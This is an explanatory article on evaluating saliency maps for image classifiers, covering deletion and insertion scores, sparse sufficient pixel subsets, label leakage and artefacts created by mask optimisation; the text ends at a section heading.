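# Faulty evidence in saliency maps: sparse noise-like inputs and misleading deletion scores

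## Saliency maps, masks and the deletion test

A saliency map gives every pixel or region of an input a score for how much that part mattered to a neural network's output. Laid over a photograph as a heat map, it might colour a dog's face red and the lawn blue, and most people will take that to show how the network recognised the dog. An attribution method is any procedure that produces such a map from a network, an input and a class. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a practical use, in which a clinician checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the map is unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes how the model behaved on that input, the clinician may trust the diagnosis on the wrong grounds.

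Experiments on image classifiers, mostly from 2017 to 2022, gave two reasons to doubt saliency maps. A network can respond strongly to a few scattered pixels that look like noise to a person. A map can also score well on the deletion test, the standard test of faithfulness, by exploiting the network's weaknesses.

### What a classifier outputs, and what a map claims about it

From the pixel values of an image, a classifier computes one number per class, the class score. These scores have no fixed scale, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

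P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives "dog" a score of 4, "cat" 2 and "fox" 1. The probability of "dog" is then 0.84. If a change to the image raises the cat score to 5 and leaves the dog score at 4, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.27. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores when they generated images to represent a class, because they wanted to avoid raising its probability merely by lowering the scores of the others. The deletion test uses probabilities, so its result can also change when only the scores of other classes change.

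A saliency map is meant to show which pixels in an image mattered most to a model's score for one class. Methods differ in how they define "mattered". *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) sorts them into three families. Gradient methods compute how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Class activation maps, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), add up the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by class, into a coarse heat map. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by sliding a grey square across the picture.

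The gradient method has the simplest justification, but its problems led much later work to turn to perturbation. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier with score S_c = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the sizes of those derivatives, so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score more than the same change to a dim one.

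Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that this reading fails for a linear classifier, the case it starts from. A linear classifier has the same w for every image, so its gradient map would be identical for a robin and a blank sheet of paper, and would carry no information about either picture. They argued that the problem is smaller in a deep network but remains, and it may explain why gradient maps highlight places where a person can find nothing relevant. They proposed instead to examine how the output changes when a region is removed.

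### Removing part of an image

Nobody can take a pixel out of a photograph and leave nothing in its place, because the network needs a full grid of numbers. Removal therefore means replacement, which Wagner and colleagues write as

e = m·x + (1 − m)·r

The mask m gives each pixel of the input image x a value from 0 to 1, which is the fraction of that pixel to keep. The reference image r supplies the fill-in values. The network receives the altered image e = m × x + (1 − m) × r, computed pixel by pixel, so a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with the fill-in value. A pixel of brightness 0.8 with a mask value of 0.25 and a fill-in value of 0.5 becomes 0.575. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur as replacements. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) add that r should have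 a very low score for the class being explained, because otherwise the score could stay high even after the whole image had been replaced.

A mask can answer two questions. A preservation mask marks the smallest part of the image that one must keep for the output to stay the same. A deletion mask marks the smallest part whose removal changes the output. Fong and Vedaldi turned each question into an optimisation over m:

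- deletion: minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(e)
- preservation: minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(e)

The term f_c(e) is the probability of class c for the altered image. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of an array's entries, so the deletion version includes a penalty, weighted by λ, for how much of the image is removed, and the preservation version includes one for how much is kept. An optimiser starts from an initial mask and adjusts it by gradient descent, over 300 steps in Fong and Vedaldi's main experiments.

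The pixels that are enough to preserve a classifier's output can be very different from the pixels that must be removed to change it. In a photograph of two dogs, one dog may be enough to preserve the output "dog", while changing the output may require removing something from both. Wagner and colleagues found that deletion generally needed fewer pixels than preservation in their experiments. Even so, some preserved sets are so sparse that a person sees only noise. Research on text classifiers calls the preservation test sufficiency and the deletion test comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so one map can beat another on one test and lose on the other without either measurement being wrong.

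Masking can also be used to check a saliency map from another method. For one photograph of a truck, such a map highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi masked a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. This suggests that the bumper was not important evidence for the class.

### The deletion and insertion scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this kind of check into a routine score. RISE is itself a perturbation method that feeds the network thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. The paper's two scores can be applied to any saliency map.

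To compute the deletion score, one ranks the pixels from most to least salient, then replaces them in that order with a constant grey, in batches, until no original pixels remain. One records the class probability for the intact image and after each batch. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map should make the probability drop early, so a lower score is better. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first. The probability should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

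In this example, an image is cut into four equal patches, and two maps rank the patches differently. The table gives the class probability after each removal.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The trapezoid rule averages each pair of neighbouring values and multiplies by the width of the step, here 0.25. For Map A the four averages are 0.60, 0.20, 0.075 and 0.035. They sum to 0.91, and a quarter of that is 0.2275. For Map B they are 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.11, which gives 0.515. Map A scores clearly better. Both curves begin and end at the same height, because the intact image and the fully grey one do not depend on the map, so the difference in score comes entirely from the order of removal.

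Reversing these curves does not give the insertion score, because the two tests use different inputs. One step of deletion leaves the three lower-ranked patches, which tests whether the network can still recognize the class without the top patch. After one step of insertion, the input is the top patch alone on a blurred background. This shows whether that patch is enough for the network to recognize the class.

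Published figures need care because conventions vary. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) keeps the original fill-ins, a constant for deletion and blur for insertion, but defines the area as a plain average over the steps. For Map A, averaging the four values after the start would give 0.1175, while the trapezoid rule gives 0.2275. With thousands of steps, the difference nearly disappears. Differences in removal order can mislead readers even more. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a deletion score in which pixels are removed from least to most relevant, so higher is better.

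Researchers welcomed the scores because they need no human labels. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared maps with what people thought important, for instance by checking whether the most salient pixel fell inside a box drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that such a test marks a faithful map as wrong whenever the network relies on something people don't expect. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map should mark the road, but the test will count this as an error because the road is outside the box around the car. In one of their examples, a standard network, ResNet50, also detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map put the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep, which no annotator would have labelled as a cow.

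The scores also took little compute, and researchers could use them to compare methods numerically. Petsiuk and colleagues reported the following for ResNet50 on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of these experiments. Grad-CAM generalises class activation maps, and LIME is a perturbation method that works on larger segments of the image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
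|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Sliding grey window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

Both scores are still in general use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) applies them to vision transformers, a newer type of network, and averages the results over black, mean-colour and blurred fill-ins. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applies them to classifiers of gigapixel images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes what they measure as the sensitivity of the output along one particular path of altered images, which is narrower than the word "faithfulness" suggests. To conclude from the scores what the network used on the original image, one has to assume that the probability fell because evidence was removed.

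### Three reasons why a probability can fall

That assumption is less safe because networks also respond to changes that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a network get it wrong, often with no visible difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the phenomenon and found such alterations by optimisation. In one set of photographs, they made a network label every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, designed changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the images were barely readable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with arithmetic. If each of n input values shifts by a tiny ε in whichever direction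 raises a linear score, and the average weight has size a, the score moves by ε·a·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, chosen for illustration, the score moves by more than 10. On this account, networks are linear enough for many invisible changes to add up in the same way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from essentially the same definition of an adversarial example.

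In the Map A example, greying out the first patch lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. That drop improves the map's deletion score, whatever caused it.

The patch may have held real evidence. In that case, it contained the dog's face, the network relied on the face, and little evidence for "dog" remains without it. This is the interpretation under which a low deletion score indicates a good map.

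Or the replacement may have added faulty evidence, which is support for or against a class that comes from artefacts of computing the explanation rather than from the image's content. Wagner and colleagues also call this adversarial evidence. When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores, they gave the example that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas may lead the classifier to report a balloon. In a deletion test, a grey shape that resembles another object can raise that object's score, which lowers the softmax probability of "dog" even if the dog's own score is unchanged. This can happen by accident, but an optimiser that searches for a mask to lower the probability can easily find such artefacts, and its mask can then work as an attack on the network.

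The last possibility is distribution shift, where the altered image is unlike anything in the training data and the network's output degrades for that reason, more or less regardless of which patch was removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report what looks like an example in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with a black far outside the normal range of intensities, the best attribution method had a deletion score of 0.346, and removing patches in random order scored 0.355. When they instead used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computation without painting over it, the best methods scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512. They think the black patches were probably so unlike the network's training data that their location hardly mattered.

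## How a few scattered pixels can produce a confident prediction

Suppose a linear unit has 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights of +0.01 or −0.01 with random signs. Its output is the sum of each input times its weight. Roughly half the terms are positive and half negative, so most of them cancel. The size of such a sum is typically the square root of the number of terms times the size of one term, which here is 100 × 0.01, or about 1. If we keep 500 inputs that all have positive weights and set the other 9,500 to zero, nothing cancels and the output is 500 × 0.01 = 5, about five times the typical size of the output with all 10,000 inputs.

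If a logistic function, the two-class version of softmax, turns the sum into a probability, a full input with a sum of +1 gets 0.73, and the 500 chosen inputs, with a sum of +5, get 0.993. The sum of 500 inputs picked at random would typically be about 0.22 above or below zero, which leaves the probability near a half. There are about 5,000 positive weights, enough for ten non-overlapping sets of 500 that each sum to +5. An input with a full sum of −1, which the unit would assign to the other class, also contains about ten such sets.

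The arithmetic is similar to that in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, except that here each input is either left unchanged or set to zero.

The toy model leaves out much of how real classifiers work. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on its neighbours, so contributions do not simply add. A zeroed input contributes nothing in the toy model, but a masked area of a photograph still has a colour, and the remaining pixels form dots and edges that the network may respond to. Real classifiers also choose among many classes. Because the toy model's weights are random, it cannot show whether the chosen inputs carry any true information about the class, a question on which researchers disagree.

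Researchers knew that models could give confident answers to nonsense before anyone looked for this in real photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), produced synthetic images that no person could recognise but that image classifiers labelled with high confidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues, in *Pathologies of neural models make interpretations difficult* (2018), cut words from sentences without changing the model's answer, until the remaining fragments made no sense to a reader. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), extended this work by using only pixels from real photographs and asked whether the meaningless remains are a property of the dataset as well as of one model.

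### Finding a sufficient input subset

Let f_c(x) be the probability that the network assigns to class c for image x, and let x_S be the same image with every pixel outside the set S masked. S is a sufficient input subset if it is a minimal set for which f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, where τ is a confidence threshold chosen in advance. Such a set corresponds to a preservation mask whose values are all 0 or 1. Masked pixels are set to the mean over all images, which is zero after the usual normalisation. Carter and colleagues presume that this value gives the network the least information.

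Backward selection starts with the whole image. A program temporarily masks each remaining pixel in turn, measures how far the network's confidence in its predicted class drops, and then permanently masks the pixel whose removal lowers confidence least. It repeats this until no pixel is left and records the order. The program then starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels, last removed first, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the subset. Because the program never revisits an earlier choice, the subset is small but not necessarily the smallest possible.

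Suppose four pixels contribute +3, +1, −1 and −2 to a score. The whole image scores 1, and the threshold is also 1. Backward selection masks the −2 pixel first, because that raises the score to 3, then the −1, the +1 and finally the +3. Restoring the pixels in reverse order starts with the +3 pixel, which passes the threshold alone. Because backward selection first masks pixels that lower the class score, the remaining pixels can score higher than the whole image.

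Backward selection takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a 32 by 32 pixel image, and Carter and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds to find one subset. A 299 by 299 pixel image would take about 4 billion runs. For images of that size they devised Batched Gradient SIS, which replaces the trial of every pixel with one gradient calculation. At each step, the method uses the derivative of the confidence with respect to each mask value to estimate the effect of masking that pixel, then masks the 100 pixels with the most favourable estimates. This takes about 900 steps per image, or one to two minutes for a batch of 32. The ordering is rough because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, and masking a pixel is a large one. But the method runs the network on the final subset to check that the confidence meets the threshold, so the subset is sufficient, though it may be larger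 than the one the slow search would have found.

### Fifty-one pixels out of 1,024

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and airplane. Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on it (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16). At a 99% confidence threshold, the average sufficient subset covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network. To a person, these pixels look like coloured specks.

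These confident predictions are partly due to overconfidence, since networks of this kind tend to assign probabilities higher than their accuracy. Carter and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax. The average subset of pixels for ResNet18 then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence, too few to conclude much from.

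The main experiment fixed the size of the subset instead of the confidence. Backward selection on every training and test image kept the last 5% of pixels, 51 per image, and set the rest to zero. Pixels were always selected for the class the network predicted, even when it was wrong, so that the true label could not influence the selection for misclassified images. The control kept a random 5% of each image's pixels. The table gives accuracy on test images, where random guessing would score 10%.

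| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

A ResNet18 trained only on whole photographs lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when 95% of each test image was removed, leaving only the selected pixels. As the four-pixel example suggests, all three networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. The same networks did no better than guessing when given randomly chosen pixels instead.

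The last two rows of the table describe new networks trained only on pixel subsets. A new ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy on selected subsets and 51.27% on random ones. So even 51 randomly scattered pixels hold enough information for a network trained on such inputs to do five times better than chance.

Networks that had not been used to select the pixel subsets, or trained on them, misclassified most of them. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the test subsets selected with it. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, was correct 25.8% of the time, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%.

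People did even worse. Four participants sorted 100 masked test images into the ten classes, first with 5% of the pixels showing, then 30%, then 50%. They got 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2% right, respectively, compared with roughly 94% for people who see whole CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues attribute the 19.2% to colour, since blue suggests sky or water and so an airplane, a ship or a bird. The participants had no training images, so the fair comparison is with the networks that trained on whole photographs and had not seen the subsets before, which scored above 92%.

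At every confidence threshold, correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which alone should have made those subsets larger, because fewer pixels could be removed before confidence fell below the threshold. Carter and colleagues conclude that decisions based on very few pixels are more error-prone and that overinterpretation is a practical problem.

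The location of the chosen pixels is a poor guide to which parts of an image a network uses. ResNet20's subsets were concentrated along the bottom edge of the picture because of the program's rule for breaking ties between pixels whose removal made no difference. Breaking ties at random moved the pixels towards the centre. Batched Gradient SIS, run on the same dataset, produced subsets concentrated at the edges. Both programs find sets of pixels that satisfy the threshold, and an image seems to contain many such sets, just as the linear unit had ten separate sets of 500.

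### Larger photographs

ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger images. Carter and colleagues tested Inception v3, an existing network with an accuracy of about 77%, using a confidence threshold of 90%. On average, 9.14% of an image was enough to reach that threshold. That is still about 8,200 pixels, so the evidence is sparse only relative to the size of the image. Averages for single classes ranged from 1.1% for bearskin, the tall fur hat, to 40.0% for English foxhound.

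Many of the pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, the subset traced the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. Over a sample of 1,000 images the pixels clustered near the borders, and Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Backgrounds may well matter, but some of the clustering could come from the gradient-based program that found these subsets, since it also favoured the borders on CIFAR-10 when the slower search did not.

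Training new networks on subsets gave a different picture from CIFAR-10. This time they kept 10% of the pixels.

| Trained on | Tested on | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 77.21% | 76.13% |
| Full images | Selected 10% | 73.87% | 45.14% |
| Full images | Random 10% | 0.75% | 0.28% |
| Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 71.37% | 65.71% |
| Random 10% | Random 10% | 64.53% | 55.70% |

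Inception v3 networks trained on random pixels came within seven percentage points of the accuracy of those trained on selected pixels. A random tenth of a 299-by-299 image has about as many pixels as a full 95-by-95 image, spread over the whole scene, so it is not very surprising that a network can learn from it. Inception v3's top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, was higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). One possible reason is that the selection keeps evidence for the top guess and discards evidence for the runners-up. For ResNet50, selected pixels stayed ahead on top-five accuracy too, though by less than two points.

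These figures support the claim that sparse pixels carry real information about ImageNet classes. They are weaker evidence that the information is meaningless to people, because the test with human participants covered only CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, that judgement is based on looking at the published examples.

### Robust training, ensembles and missing pixels

Carter and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples to make it resist them. It too gave at least 99% confidence to sparse, meaningless-looking subsets of pixels, although earlier research had suggested that such networks respond to more meaningful features. Carter and colleagues show example images but do not report the average size of these subsets. The examples show that the network can overinterpret, but not whether it does so less than the others.

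Ensembling helped somewhat. Averaging the class scores of five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.17% to 96.07%, and the ensemble needed larger subsets to reach the same confidence. Carter and colleagues explain this by noting that subsets don't carry over between networks. If each network relies on different pixels, an input has to contain several of these signals before the average becomes confident.

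The linear unit behaves similarly. If we average five units with independent random signs, only about 312 of the 10,000 inputs have a positive weight in all five, and their average weight is 0.01. About 1,560 more are positive in four of the five, with an average weight of 0.006. Reaching a sum of 5 therefore takes 625 inputs, compared with 500 for a single unit.

Input dropout sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in every training and test image. For ResNet18, it lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.17% to 94.15% but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other corruptions, from 75.08% to 80.35%. The sufficient subsets grew here too, and the suggested explanation is that random gaps break up fragile patterns. Another possible reason is that the network was trained on images with masked pixels, so a heavily masked image is a smaller distribution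 shift for it.

Success for both remedies is measured by the size of the subset. The argument for this measure is that people classify images better when more pixels are visible. That is true almost by construction, and it does not show that a subset of a given size has become more meaningful. Carter and colleagues call both remedies partial but recommend them for high-stakes uses, and they trace the underlying problem to the training data.

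### A signal in the data or a product of the search

Carter and colleagues say that a model overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They regard these subsets of pixels as valid statistical signals, because a new network trained only on subsets of the training images can classify subsets of unseen test images. If so, a saliency map of scattered specks may accurately show that the model relies on pixels that mean nothing to a person, and an attribution method that always produces sensible-looking maps may be leaving out some of what the model uses.

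They also distinguish the subsets from adversarial examples because the pixels that remain are unmodified. But 90 or 95% of the pixels in each input have been replaced, and on CIFAR-10 a program chose which ones by querying the network half a million times per image. A search that thorough can find patterns the network would never have used on its own.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) tested this in an appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. They took four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. They then used the gradient-based search to look for a subset of each photograph that would make a vision transformer predict each label. They found one in all twenty cases, with confidence above 90%. None of these labels was the network's prediction for the original photograph,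 so the subsets cannot explain that prediction. Chefer and colleagues conclude that finding a sufficient subset does not show that the classifier used those pixels, and they liken the procedure to an adversarial attack.

The linear unit example leads us to expect this result, since some subsets of the unit's inputs give +5 and others give −5, whatever the full sum is. But the demonstration covers only twenty image-label pairs, and Chefer and colleagues did not train a new network on the subsets they found. They also don't report the subsets' sizes, so a subset for a wrong label may need many more pixels than one for the predicted label. If so, the sizes would still carry some information about the network's actual prediction.

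They also accept that classifiers take shortcuts. They used a different attribution method and found transformers relying on the background or on a small part of the object. They then fine-tuned the transformers on 1,500 images to concentrate the relevance maps on the object. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.0 points on ObjectNet, a test set that varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, but fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet images. These results support the suspicion that classifiers rely on backgrounds, without using sufficient subsets as evidence.

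The two groups are partly answering different questions. One is whether scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 images contain class information, which training new networks can help answer. The other is whether a particular network relied on those pixels when it classified the whole photograph. The any-label result is a strong objection to inferring such reliance from a sufficient subset. It doesn't settle whether the dataset contains class information in scattered pixels, and the evidence from new networks on that question also has a weakness.

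### Whether the choice of pixels gives the answer away

A subset of pixels can carry information both in the pixels' values and in which pixels were selected. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. It examines L2X, an attribution method that jointly trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the class from the selection. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image. The value of one pixel, black or white, reveals almost nothing about the digit, but the selecting network had already classified the digit and encoded the class in the position of the pixel it selected. The paper proves that one pixel is enough for such a code whenever there are at least as many pixels as classes.

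Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical example in which an explanation highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals whether pneumonia is likely. They say an explanation encodes the label if knowing which inputs the method selected changes the probability of the label, even when the values of those inputs are already known. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in much the same way. Mask leakage, in which the positions or shape of the removed pixels carry the information, is a special case that researchers have measured in other experiments.

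Something similar may have happened in the overinterpretation experiment. Carter and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which is inferred here from their figures. They trained networks of one type on pixel subsets selected by another type, and this worked for all six pairings. They took this as proof that the subsets hold predictive signals regardless of architecture. The table compares these networks with the ones that selected the subsets.

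| Subsets selected by | Selector's accuracy on full images | New network | New network's accuracy on the subsets | Same type of network on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | ResNet20 | 94.88% | 92.52% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | VGG16 | 94.88% | 93.69% |
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | ResNet18 | 92.53% | 95.17% |
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | VGG16 | 92.47% | 93.69% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | ResNet20 | 92.05% | 92.52% |
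| VGG16 | 93.69% | ResNet18 | 92.57% | 95.17% |

ResNet20, which has about a fortieth of ResNet18's parameters, was more accurate on the 5% of each image's pixels that ResNet18 selected than on the full image. When ResNet18 was given the pixels ResNet20 selected, its accuracy fell to ResNet20's level. The pattern is stronger on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, where ResNet20 scores 69.44% on full images and 75.14% on ResNet18's subsets, while ResNet18 scores 75.08% on full images. Accuracy follows that of the network that selected the pixels, as expected if the subsets encode that network's prediction.

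The selection could leak the predicted class through the pixels' values rather than their positions. ResNet18 might keep blue pixels whenever it predicts "ship", and a new network could then learn that blue specks mean ship, even for photographs that contain little blue. A result from Carter and colleagues favours this explanation over a code in exact positions. When they trained on the selected subsets with random crops and mirror flips, which move the pixels, ResNet18's accuracy fell only from 94.96% to 94.51%. Accuracy should have fallen further if the code depended on exact positions, although a pattern in the pixels' relative positions could survive a small shift.

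Backward selection also differs from L2X, which trains two networks together and so rewards them for developing a code. Backward selection has no second network trained to read its subsets, so any code in them would be a by-product. Selecting for the predicted class, never the true one, also limits what can leak. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a selection made from the input alone cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the full input ideally could. Such a selection can still make the predicted class look more likely than the full input does, because it may leave out evidence against that class.

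### What each reading predicts

If the subsets are signals in the data, scattered pixels should be informative even when chosen at random, and they are. Networks trained on random 5% subsets scored about 51%. Random selection cannot leak the class, so this score is a safe lower bound on the class information in 51 scattered pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The dispute is over the rise from 51% to 95%. On ImageNet, the corresponding gap for Inception v3 is only seven points.

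If the search works like an attack, it should find a subset for any label, and networks not used in the search should do poorly on those subsets. Chefer and colleagues' twenty pairs fit the first prediction. Other networks scored 25.8 to 29.2% on ResNet18's subsets, which roughly fits the second. Those scores are still well above the 10% that networks without special training get on random pixels, so the selected pixels contain something that other networks can recognise.

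Two controls should show whether the choice of pixels itself reveals the label, but neither Carter and colleagues nor Chefer and colleagues ran them. The first would keep the positions of the selected pixels, paint them all the same colour and train a new network on the result. Accuracy well above 10%, the level expected by chance, would have to come from the positions. The second would combine the two existing experiments by assigning every training and test photograph a random label, finding a subset of pixels for that label and training a new network to predict the label from the subset. The random labels have no connection with the photographs, so any success on the test subsets would come from the search for subsets. If the new network scored near 95%, the same score on the original subsets would be very weak evidence about CIFAR-10, whereas a score near 10% would make Carter and colleagues'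 interpretation much stronger than it is now.

These experiments are several years old, and there appears to be no published repeat of them on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent papers address different questions. *Less is More* (2025) selects small subsets of the input as explanations for the predictions of multimodal models such as CLIP, which links images to text. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how interpretable six vision transformers are to people. An ordinary supervised model scored 86 on its localisation measure, while four newer foundation models, which train on broader data for general use, scored between 71 and 79.7. These scores give little reason to assume that newer models rely on evidence people would recognise, but the study did not test whether a few scattered pixels can produce a confident prediction in them.

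## How optimising a mask can create evidence the image did not contain

The search for sufficient input subsets either kept a pixel or replaced it, whereas gradient descent on Fong and Vedaldi's masks can adjust every pixel of the image slightly at each step. This makes gradient descent fast, but it also means that gradient descent can lower a class probability by altering the image in ways that have little to do with removing an object.

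### The gradient of the mask objective

Written out pixel by pixel, the deletion objective is

J(m) = f_c(e) + λ Σ_i (1 − m_i), with e_i = m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·r_i

Changing m_i changes only pixel i of the altered image e, at the rate x_i − r_i. The chain rule then gives

∂J/∂m_i = (x_i − r_i) · ∂f_c(e)/∂e_i − λ

Gradient descent moves each mask value against this derivative. Where the first term is larger than λ, the mask value falls and the pixel fades towards its fill-in value. If the fill-in value is zero and the mask starts at 1 everywhere, the first term is initially the pixel value times the gradient of the class probability. At later steps, the gradient is computed on the altered image, which may look less and less like a photograph.

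An adversarial attack that lowers the same probability uses the same derivative, ∂f_c/∂e_i, and moves each pixel against it. The factor (x_i − r_i) adds a restriction, because a mask can only move a pixel between its original value and its fill-in value. If brightening a pixel would lower the probability but the fill-in is darker, the mask leaves that pixel unchanged. However, a mask can change a pixel all the way to its fill-in value, while attacks usually limit each pixel to a tiny change.

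The search can still change the output substantially under this restriction. Suppose the linear unit has 10,000 inputs equal to 1 and weights of ±0.01, and the fill-in value is 0. Gradient descent dims the roughly 5,000 inputs with positive weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Dimming them by 5% lowers the sum by 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.5. An attack that could move all 10,000 inputs by 0.05 in either direction would lower it by 5, so the mask has half the attack's effect. If the sum was +1, it is now −1.5, and the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.18 although no input has changed by more than 5%.

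The size penalty does not discourage this. Dimming 5,000 inputs by 5% adds 250λ to the penalty and lowers the sum by 2.5. Completely removing 250 of the supporting inputs does the same. The two masks therefore score equally on the objective, even though the first slightly dims half the image and the second marks 250 specific pixels.

In the linear unit, the dimmed inputs did support the class, but a deep network also responds to patterns, and a mask can create new ones. Suppose a row of sky pixels all have brightness 0.8 and the fill-in value is 0.5. A mask that alternates between 1 and 0 turns the row into 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5. A neuron that measures the difference between neighbouring pixels gave 0 on the plain sky and now gives 0.3. If stripes raise the network's score for another class, the probability of the original class falls, and the saliency map marks the sky as important. The stripes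 are faulty evidence because they come entirely from the mask.

### The first artefact masks

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi optimised masks for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and some of the masks added patterns that were not in the image. For a photograph of a cup, they minimised the probabilities of the top five classes, using constant, noise and blur fill-ins together. The mask added structured swirls along the rim of the cup. For another photograph they used only a constant colour, and the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole. GoogLeNet no longer recognised either altered picture. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colours and noise produced artefacts more easily than blur, because these fill-ins allow sharp contrasts.

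In parallel work, Dabkowski and Gal (2017, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*) multiplied a photograph of a tabby cat by a mask whose effect a person can hardly see, and the classifier no longer recognised a tabby cat. They also warned that filling a region with a plain colour can add evidence, since a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe".

Neither paper treats these artefacts as meaningless. Fong and Vedaldi accept that the artefacts explain part of how the network behaves, but they wanted to describe its behaviour in normal use, where such images almost never occur. Their masks also reacted to adversarial patterns already present in the input. A classifier trained on the masks told attacked images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy, and applying the masks to 5,000 attacked images restored the network's original label in 40.64% of cases.

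### Asking for an explanation of the least likely class

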